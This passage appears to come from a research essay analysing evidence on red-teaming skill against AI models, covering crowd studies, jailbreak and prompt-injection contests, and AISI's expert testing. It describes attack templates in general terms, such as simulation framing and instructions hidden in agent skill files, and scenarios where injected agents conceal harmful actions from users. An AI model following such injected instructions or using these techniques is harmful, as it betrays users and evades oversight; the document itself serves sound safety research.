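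According to Feffer and colleagues, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. But the four features in the table explained only about 6% of the variance in results. Adding the area of harm, the original instructions and the target raised this to just 10%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

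The main limitation is that the attackers were models, not people. Feffer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they used a stronger model as the attacker and when they used it as the target, so the findings do not depend on one weak attacker. They still say simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

People might well respond differently, especially to definitions. The attacking model could refuse to take part, and the researchers had to switch off its step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. A definition that makes a model more cautious would not usually make a professional red teamer more cautious. It might instead help the tester notice a failure, as Ines would have to do if she were checking advice about refunds. The experiment could not have detected this benefit, because a separate model judged every reply by the same criteria, whatever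 instructions the attacker received.

Even so, the results are a good reason to publish the instructions along with the success rate. They also affect comparisons between red teamers. If Ines finds more failures than a colleague whose instructions had no examples, the reason may be that her instructions were better.

### What a list leaves out

A newcomer with a good list of 35 techniques, as many as Inie and colleagues recorded, would know what has worked before but would still have to decide which technique to try first and when to give up on it.

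Suppose only one of the 35 techniques works on the shop's new assistant, and it works on 10% of attempts. A newcomer who has time for 70 attempts and tries each technique twice has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of success. If Ines can narrow the list to five techniques that include the right one, she can use her 70 attempts to try each 14 times, which gives her a 1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 77% chance. Both have the same list, so the difference comes from her choice of which techniques to try.

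Concentrating on five techniques helps her if they include the right one more than about a quarter of the time (0.19 / 0.77). Five picked at random would include it one time in seven, so she needs some judgment, but it can be far from perfect.

Knowing when to drop a technique is just as useful, and the number of failures is a poor guide. Suppose Ines thinks a technique is equally likely to work on 10% of attempts or on none. After ten failures, the probability that it works is still 0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 1), or 26%, and after twenty it is 11%. She can often learn more by reading one refusal closely, and she would not have learned from a list of techniques to look for the remark about staff.

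Some of this judgment can probably be written down. A red team could adapt the breadth-first process that Nosco and colleagues tested on novice hackers. Beginners would make a fixed number of attempts with each strategy, save every refusal and hand the most promising to somebody like Ines. This would make better use of her time, though it might not teach the beginners to choose as she does.

To teach that, somebody would have to record entire sessions, including the dead ends, and ask the red teamer to explain each change of course, much as researchers questioned the neonatal nurses. This may work less well if Ines's explanations are wrong, which is quite possible given that early red teamers compared themselves to alchemists. A developer could also train a model to attack other models, which wouldn't require explanations, but people could then study only the model's behaviour.

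A trial could show how much of the skill such material conveys. The organisers would randomly assign newcomers to four groups and give them all the same number of hours to prepare. The first would practise without help, the second would get a list of techniques, the third would get the list and annotated recordings, and the fourth would work alongside an expert. All the newcomers would then attack the same model with the same instructions.

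If the third group did as well as the fourth, personal contact would matter less for red teamers than it did for the laser builders. If the second group did no better than the first, the taxonomies would be of little use for training, even if they are useful for keeping records. The organisers should then repeat the test on a next-generation model, because a course that only teaches people to break the current model would soon need replacing.

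## Crowds and competitions that attack AI models

Contests and crowd-sourced projects provide the largest record of many people attacking the same AI models. A small minority of participants usually makes most of the attempts and gets most of the successes. They may be much more skilled than the others, or they may just try more often, and most published figures don't show which.

### Crowd workers in 2022

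*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from the AI developer Anthropic, which paid 324 American crowd workers to talk to an AI assistant and try to get it to say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

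The researchers assigned workers to models at random, so nobody could score well by picking weak ones. They used a program to score how harmful the replies were and estimated how each worker compared with the average. Some workers were clearly more effective than others. This is fair evidence that people differ in skill, but part of the difference may come from the topics they chose. Requests for advice on violence, for example, seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language.

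Raters also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the attacker's own rating included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. With agreement this low, a ranking of red teamers could depend a good deal on who does the rating.

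The number of attacks a worker made also did not indicate how good the attacks were. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some reused one fill-in-the-blank request, changing a word or two each time.

The crowd made nearly 39,000 attacks, but its members had similar ideas and evidently left whole kinds of failure untested. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a type of role-play attack that did not appear in the workers' data. Nobody in the crowd tried to get malicious code from the models, although the models had learned from code as well as prose.

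### What counts as an attempt

Later contests mostly set goals that a program could check. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a contest in which more than 2,800 people tried to make models print an exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could test as many prompts as they liked on a practice page and then submit their best ones. Of the practice prompts, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the submitted ones, because most people submitted prompts they had already seen succeed.

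Three other collections of attacks show similar gaps. Crucible is a website of AI hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode, whose records Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyse in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Gray Swan, another security company, has run two large contests against AI agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on the first, which offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 models. The second dealt only with indirect prompt injection, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

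| Contest or site | People | Attempts | Attempts that worked | Success by another measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 | 560,161 | 7.7% | 83.2% of submitted prompts |
| Crucible | 1,674 | 214,271 | 2.0% | 48.8% of puzzles a person tried |
| Gray Swan's first agent contest | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 3.4% | 12.7% of sessions |
| Gray Swan's injection contest | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | 12.8% of submissions |

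Comparing red teamers from different contests requires using the same measure for both and knowing what the organisers rewarded. HackAPrompt gave more points for shorter prompts, and contestants had solved nine of its ten challenges within a few days. After that, much of the competition was about shortening attacks that already worked, which is a different skill from finding a failure.

### Fifty people with most of the successes

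The injection contest has the most useful figures on how success is spread. Contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, they had to use hidden text to make an AI agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In one, they had to make an agent that was sorting a user's email mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

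The top 50 participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the successes and roughly 88% of the attempts. If the same 50 people led on both counts, they averaged about 4,780 attempts and 152 successes each, while the other 414 averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. Both groups would then have succeeded on 3.2% of their attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of skilled participants seem to have had a disproportionate influence on the results. The figures do show that a few participants who made many attempts had such an influence, but their share of the successes was no larger than their share of the attempts. One would expect it to be larger if skill set them apart.

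This doesn't prove that everybody was equally good. The 50 people with the most successes may not be quite the same 50 who made the most attempts, and success rates could vary a lot within the group. Skilled contestants may also have taken on harder targets. Only 0.5% of attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. A contestant who concentrated on Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be much more skilled than one who concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Pro and still have a lower success rate. The organisers hid the models' names, but contestants could switch models whenever they liked and would soon have noticed which ones were easier to attack.

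Effort may also be partly a result of skill. People who succeed early have a reason to continue, particularly when there is prize money, and those who keep failing tend to quit.

### Equal odds and unequal effort

Suppose two contestants, Mara and Tom, each have a 3.2% chance of success on every attempt. Mara is between jobs and makes 4,800 attempts, while Tom has one free evening and makes 79. Mara can expect about 154 successes and Tom about 2.5, with an 8% chance that Tom has none at all. A leaderboard that counts successes would make Mara look far more skilled than Tom, though they are equally good.

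Now suppose Tom is twice as good as Mara, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. He can expect about five successes and will still finish far behind her.

Dividing successes by attempts removes Mara's advantage, but it brings back the problem of luck. A contestant with the average 3.2% chance of success per attempt will get five or more successes in 79 attempts about 11% of the time. If all 414 of the less active contestants had made 79 attempts at that rate, about 45 of them would have appeared twice as good as average. Most contestants make too few attempts for anyone to judge their skill.

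Counting attempts is also a poor way to measure effort, because some attempts take much longer than others. Ines, the red teamer at the online shop, reads each refusal closely before she writes her next message, so she might make 20 attempts in the time that someone else makes 200. Her success rate per attempt would look excellent even if her rate per hour were ordinary, so a fair contest would report both.

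### Templates that work widely

A few attacks in the injection contest worked in many scenarios after only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues found them by using a program to group successful attacks with very similar wording, then keeping the groups that covered at least three scenarios.

| General idea of the attack | Scenarios | Models | Attacks in group | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
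| Imitates a formal document with new rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses visual formatting to make rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Assigns the model a made-up set of ethics | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless content and then changes course | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios was the work of a single person. This may be strong evidence that a few people have a rare talent, but it may also reflect how the program grouped the attacks. It sorted them by wording, and people tend to reuse their own wording, so attacks that expressed the same idea in different words would probably have ended up in different groups. The contestants who wrote these templates may also have been among the busiest, and so had the most chances to find one.

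The most successful template used a common idea. Contestants presented the task as a simulation, game or story in 9,263 attempts, and 3.7% of these worked, barely above the contest average. Reading in a list of techniques that simulations sometimes work would have taught a newcomer very little about how to write this template.

The same is true of most of the other ideas people tried. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. These averages may understate the differences between strategies, because a typical attempt combined about four of them and the best ones for coding agents were mostly not the best ones for other agents. Still, knowing the general strategies doesn't seem to have helped much without knowing where and how to use them. This fits the earlier argument that a list of techniques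 leaves out how to choose between them.

Once someone has written a good template, through skill or luck, other people can use it with hardly any skill, at least until developers train their models to resist it. In Gray Swan's first contest, one template with a blank for the forbidden request got a Google model to misbehave in 58% of the scenarios.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues also tested how well attacks carry over between models. They took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran each one on every model that could take part in the scenario. They put the results in a table called a transfer matrix, with a row for each model the attacks had originally succeeded against and a column for each model they were rerun on.

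Attacks carried over much better from Claude Opus 4.5 to other models than from other models to it. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on more than 10% of tries against every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where they worked on 1% to 5%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on 1% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did much better against weaker models.

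Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the earlier contest. They also found that attacks carried over well between models from the same developer, presumably because those models share weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions to beat a robust model, whereas cruder attacks are enough to beat a weak one. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, probably the easier ones, and an attack in an easy scenario would be more likely to work on other models whatever its quality. Comparing attacks that beat different models within those 13 scenarios would show how much of the pattern remains.

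Contestants may instead have developed attacks on weaker models and then tried the best of them on Claude Opus 4.5. In that case, many of the 44 attacks would have worked on other models before they beat Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that reusing attacks this way may have made them look more transferable than they are.

An attack that worked once doesn't always work again on the same model, so some of the failures in the matrix may be attacks that would have succeeded on a second try.

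The researchers also tried the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The collection of old attacks therefore lost most of its effectiveness with one new release.

All of this evidence is about whether attacks transfer between models, and it is almost no help in judging the skill of the people who wrote them. Someone whose attack failed on Claude Opus 4.5 might have beaten it the next day with a different one, while an attack that worked on every model might have been its writer's single lucky idea.

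Researchers could learn more about skill transfer from the contest's full records. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the records could show whether the contestants who did best against the Claude models also did best against the GPT models, and whether they used different techniques against each.

### People who automate their attacks

Crucible's records cover 400 days and 30 puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret it has been told to protect. Effort was even more uneven than in the injection contest. The median user made 18 attempts, but the average was 128 because a few people made thousands. One person made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

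Mulla and colleagues report that 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle and take this as a sign of how hard the puzzles were. It could equally reflect how soon people gave up, and many of those users may have been capable. About 2% of attempts across the site succeeded, and at that rate a person who makes 18 attempts has a 70% chance of solving nothing. The actual share who solved nothing was lower, probably because many people started with easy puzzles, on which more than a quarter of attempts could succeed.

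Mulla and colleagues' main finding is that people solved puzzles more often when they used a program to send at least some of their attacks. Each puzzle that a person tried counted as one case. People solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases with some automation and 47.6% of cases done entirely by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved any automation.

The comparison is hard to interpret because people chose whether to automate. Someone who sends three messages out of curiosity and leaves counts as a failed manual attempt. The automated group contains few of these casual visitors, because hardly anyone writes a program before deciding to put effort into a puzzle. People who can write such a program probably also know more about how models work, so they might have done better than average by hand.

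There is some bias in the other direction, because people had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in a couple of minutes. They tended to use programs on the harder puzzles, which would make automation look worse than it is. Comparing people on the same puzzle reduces this bias, and on most puzzles the automated attacks still did better. But often very few people automated their attacks. On the most popular puzzle, only about 2% of the 831 users did, and they did slightly worse than the others.

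Another problem is that the researchers couldn't see whether a program had sent a message, so they inferred it from people's behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier in which the number of messages was still the strongest signal. Language models then reviewed the likely cases. A very persistent person could therefore be classed as automated, and the comparison is partly between people who made many attempts and people who made few. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

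These numbers alone could produce a large gap. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of working, 8 attempts give a 1.6% chance of at least one success and 472 give a 61% chance. Automation would still be useful if it only let people try more often, but it would be replacing patience more than skill.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the ideas and programs try the variations. The advice is sensible, but their data don't clearly support it. People who combined automated and manual sessions on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, while those who used only automation solved it 76.9%. The first group may have switched methods because they were stuck. A better experiment would give a random half of the users a ready-made attack program and compare how many puzzles each half solved in the same number of hours.

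### Does experience help?

Most of the evidence on whether experienced red teamers do best in these contests is indirect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic chose participants partly for their experience. The contest tested a model guarded by classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything dangerous. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

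About 183 people actively participated, including professors, professional red teamers and motivated newcomers. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, about 26 hours each, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions by the strictest standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

Everyone failed at the main task, so that result doesn't show whether the professionals were better than the newcomers. The partial results are more informative, but Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points for their length. Both methods take ingenuity, but not necessarily the kind that would help a real attacker.

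One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company found that a programming error had let the model keep writing briefly after a classifier flagged its answer. The participant had found a real fault in the surrounding software rather than in the classifiers, which a traditional hacker might also notice.

A follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence that expertise matters. It tested a later version of the system with another bounty. Participants sent 569,000 messages and found five serious weaknesses, but none that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, so their success may be due as much to time and tools as to experience.

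The winning HackAPrompt teams described their methods, which had little in common. The first-place team spent days on trial and error, kept track of its failures and near misses, and used a program only to shorten its final answer to the ninth of the ten challenges. It credited its success to its members' diverse backgrounds. The second-place team built its own testing page and a searchable archive of old prompts, and got several of its best results by trying prompts from one challenge on another. The third-place team worked out its ideas by hand and automated the tedious parts.

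Only the top three teams were asked for accounts, so what they said is weak evidence for what red teamers should do. For example, the top two teams kept good records, whereas most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did not, but many losing teams may have kept good records too.

Repeated contests would be a much better source of evidence on whether red-teaming skill lasts. Gray Swan ran both of its agent contests on the same website, so it could check whether the people who led the first also led the second, after adjusting for how many attempts they made. The Good Judgment Project could show that forecasting skill lasts because it followed the same people from year to year. A similar record for red teamers would be more useful than another million attempts by people whose results aren't tracked across contests.

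### A crowd against one person

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people with programs at breaking models. In a contest, more than 500 participants used prompt injection to attack models with various defences. In 29 of the scenarios, the researchers also ran an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote attacks and kept the promising ones.

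The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 tries at each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, so the crowd scored 100%. But only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

A crowd can break every scenario even if none of its members is an expert. If 50 people each have a 10% chance of breaking a scenario, and their chances are independent, together they will break 99.5% of scenarios on average. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the crowd, because the program had only one run at each scenario and would probably have done better with several. They also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

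A company that wants to find as many failures as possible may not mind whether they come from one brilliant tester or fifty ordinary ones. The difference matters a great deal when the company can afford only one or two testers, or can't give a crowd access to an unreleased model, because it then has to choose individuals. A contest leaderboard is a poor way to choose them if it mostly reflects how much free time people had.

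## An expert team against successive models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has a red team that attacks one new AI system after another, whereas contest participants change from one event to the next. The team looks for ways around a system's safeguards, which include the model's training to refuse and any separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies.

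AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, though it may not have tried to jailbreak all of them.

This record shows that the team has kept up with new models, but not that its members are unusually skilled. If the team broke a system with an attack that anyone can look up, a novice might have done as well. The time the team took to break each system is more informative.

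### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compares two systems released six months apart, testing both with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known attack. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as an increase in the time required to find jailbreaks, but the two times measure different work. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that somebody else had invented, and don't include the time the inventor spent. If the inventor had needed five hours, inventing an attack would have become only about 40% slower. The rest of the increase would have come from blocking attacks that were already public. Blocking those attacks improves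 security, especially against people who can't invent their own, but it hinders experts much less.

The team was also learning, which biases the figure in the other direction. Xander Davies says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at AISI came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The team also gets to know particular developers' defences. OpenAI describes AISI's testing of its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. If the team had become twice as fast between the two tests, it would have needed 14 hours to break the second system with its earlier skills, an 84-fold increase. AISI could estimate this effect by keeping an old system running and asking experts who had never seen it to break it with current methods.

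Luck matters too, because there is only one search time for each system. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the ratio between two search times will be more than 39 times too high in 2.5% of cases and more than 39 times too low in another 2.5%. An observed ratio of 40 would therefore be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,560. The assumption of a constant chance is crude, particularly for an attack that somebody looked up. Having several experts work separately on each system would give a far more reliable figure.

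Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and gives other comparisons that differ almost as much.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

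The team could succeed within minutes or need several hours, depending on the request. AISI explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring programs, cover only one kind of misuse. Requests with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without hindering ordinary users. Models with publicly available weights are much easier to break, because anyone can cheaply remove their refusal training.

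Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who leaves such a program running overnight may record few working hours.

### Measurements from 2026

Developers publish some of AISI's newer results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

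The six hours was for hacking and the seven in AISI's earlier comparison was for biology, so the lower figure doesn't mean that progress had stopped. Six hours is also far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology. OpenAI may have extended its stronger safeguards to hacking, although Davies was describing a different model and may have had other requests in mind.

AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the next release, GPT-5.6, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. It found them in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI addressed the attacks AISI reported, and AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

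In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and credited new training techniques. It ran new automated attacks and checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked. Such checks are useful, but even if a model resists every known attack, someone could still find a new jailbreak in an afternoon. A measure of how many hours experts need to find one would be easier to compare with AISI's earlier results.

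Outside figures of this kind may become scarcer. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give AISI their new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. That test measures how well a model can hack, not how hard it is to jailbreak. If developers choose which models AISI's red team may attack, they may choose the ones they are most confident about, which would make the record exaggerate progress.

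### One model before and after hardening

AISI's comparisons involve different models and sometimes different requests. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *IH-Challenge* by having people attack the same model with and without extra training. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The model's provider comes first, followed by the application's developer, the user, and any text the model reads through its tools.

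The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. In one, the provider tells the model to keep a PIN secret and a user tries to extract it. During training, a second model kept writing new attacks and a short program checked the replies.

The researchers then paid 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school to doctorates, to attack three versions of the system: the original model, the hardened model, and the hardened model monitoring its own replies for violations. In the third version, an attack failed if the monitor caught it. Each worker had ten assignments, each with a different type of task.

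For each combination of version and task type, the researchers set aside $30 per assigned tester, usually $510 in total, and divided it among those who succeeded. The only tester to solve a hard task could therefore earn the whole amount. This encouraged testers to persist with hard tasks and gave them a reason not to share their attacks. Sharing would have made weaker testers look better than they were.

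| Version | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Share of tasks with a success | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Hardened | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Workers succeeded on about a third as many tasks against the hardened model, even though they made 60% more attempts per task, so the difference in success per attempt is even larger, almost fourfold. The table covers 804 tasks, whereas ten assignments each would make 1,270, so some results seem to be missing. But the three versions have similar numbers of tasks, so the missing results probably don't explain the difference.

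The test favoured the hardened model in one respect, because people attacked it on the same types of task it had trained on. On other material, a separate collection of conversations, it handled conflicts between the developer and the user correctly 95% of the time, up from 83%, but its score for conflicts between the provider and the developer stayed at 86%.

The table also pools all the workers, so it doesn't show whether those who did best against the original model also did best against the hardened one. Even individual results might not settle this. A worker with three or four assignments against the hardened model would average 0.4 successes, so most people would score zero regardless of skill. Measuring whether skill carries over to a well-defended model takes many more tasks per person.

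### Rebuilding published techniques

If hardening makes known attacks fail, a red teamer's stock of techniques should quickly become less useful. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested this for indirect prompt injection against agents that operate a web browser. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 42% to 98% for attacks on agents that use computers. Saban wrote attacks by hand, some based on descriptions in those studies, and tried them on the then-current Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

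None of the 140 attempts on tasks with several steps worked. Two others appeared to work, but Saban excluded their task because its correct answer had changed during the experiment. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Only 40 of the 140 attempts closely followed the published techniques, and for those the rate could be as high as 9%.

The rebuilt attacks may have been weak from the start, so this is weaker evidence that the techniques had aged than it appears. In some of the original studies, a program refined the wording over many trials, and the researchers never released the final wording. One study reported a 98% success rate against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whereas Saban's first set of handwritten attacks succeeded in 7% of single-step tests on it. Saban believes the optimised wording mattered more than the general idea.

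The obvious check would be to try the rebuilt attacks on the models the originals had beaten, but for four of the six studies Saban audited, the main target was no longer available and the researchers hadn't released the optimised text. Saban also tried a simple automated search for better wording. It failed in all 100 attempts, but it made only five tries at each combination of task and starting attack and cost about $10.

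Anthropic results that Saban cites are better evidence that attack methods become less effective against newer models. Under repeated attacks through a browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 49.36% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 in 1.29%. The method lost nearly all its effectiveness in one release, a steeper fall than that of the contest attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

The two models that resisted Saban's browser attacks were much more vulnerable as coding agents. Saban hid malicious instructions in files that tell the agent how to do particular jobs. The most successful method against Sonnet 4.6 worked in all 40 attempts, and the most successful against GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100. Averaged over all the methods, the success rate was 33% against Sonnet 4.6 and 67% against GPT-5.4.

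A red teamer whose browser attacks stopped working could therefore have switched to coding agents and found plenty of failures there, much as Ines changed her approach when the shop replaced its assistant. Saban's fixed attacks could not change in this way, so their failure is evidence about whether techniques carry over to new models, not whether skill does.

### Smarter models or better defences

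Models may be getting harder to break because they are more capable or because developers invest more in defending them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) emphasise capability in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, one attacking the other, after retraining the attackers not to refuse. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests.

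Their attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try worked, using whichever of the four methods did best. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the formula is

gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 68%. The gap is positive if the attacker has the higher score and negative if the target does. Much of the discussion of a "widening" gap therefore concerns a number that is falling further below zero.

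For the median trend across targets, *k* is 1.73 and *b* is −0.79. An attacker whose score equals the target's should then succeed on 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red teamer by a fixed exam score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.175. Against two hypothetical targets, the formula gives:

- **Target with a score of 0.80.** Its logit is 1.386, so the gap is 0.789. The right-hand side is 1.73 × 0.789 − 0.79 = 0.575, which corresponds to a success rate of 64%.
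- **Target with a score of 0.95.** Its logit is 2.944, so the gap is −0.769. The right-hand side is 1.73 × (−0.769) − 0.79 = −2.120, which corresponds to 11%.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast on this basis that human red teaming will lose effectiveness as models surpass people.

The formula treats a stronger attacker and a weaker target as interchangeable, but the evidence about attackers is more direct. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, so only the attacker changes along each line. These lines show convincingly that more capable models are better attackers. Measuring the effect of a more capable target requires comparing different targets, and newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safety training, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

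The comparison still has some predictive value. A curve fitted to the open Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for several leading models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their exam scores implied, and the researchers left them out of the median trend. These outliers support the investment explanation, because the researchers think intensive safety training made them unusually robust. The researchers also advise developers that such training is worthwhile.

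Davies argues that investment has been the main cause of improvement. The strongest evidence is the model that took five hours to break for biological requests but 10 minutes for some others. Differences in capability can't explain that gap, because both times are for the same model. Results for GPT-5-Mini also support this. It scored 83% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, both before and after hardening, yet people's success against it fell by two-thirds.

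Greater capability has not stopped AISI either. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Despite this improvement, AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

Results from Gray Swan's two contests against AI agents also suggest that capability matters less than investment. AISI used attacks from the first contest and found that GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variance in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which also corresponds to about 10% of the variance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

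These correlations are weaker evidence against the capability explanation than they look. The second contest had only 13 models, and its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could have a large effect. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more robust. Attempts worked more than twice as often on Haiku 4.5 as on Opus 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. This pattern fits the capability explanation, though it could also arise if Anthropic trained the larger models differently.

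The two sides also studied different ranges of model capability. The contests mostly used leading models from about the same time, while Panfilov and colleagues included everything from a very small Llama model to OpenAI's o3. Capability could make a big difference across that range and still explain little about which of today's leading models is hardest to break. For differences among those models, the evidence favours Davies. A cleaner test would give models of several sizes identical safety training and have the same people attack all of them.

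### One exam score for a person

The forecast for people depends on a score of 0.898, which Panfilov and colleagues assumed. They didn't check it by giving red teamers the exam and comparing their scores with their success at breaking models. The assumption matters a lot when targets are very capable. Against the target with a score of 0.95, the formula gives the following results.

| Assumed human score | Forecast attack success rate |
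|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% |
| 0.898 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 31% |

A model's exam score is a reasonable stand-in for its attacking ability, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in most others. People's abilities are more uneven. An excellent chemist may be bad at deceiving a chatbot, and some of the early red teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed had no more than a high-school education.

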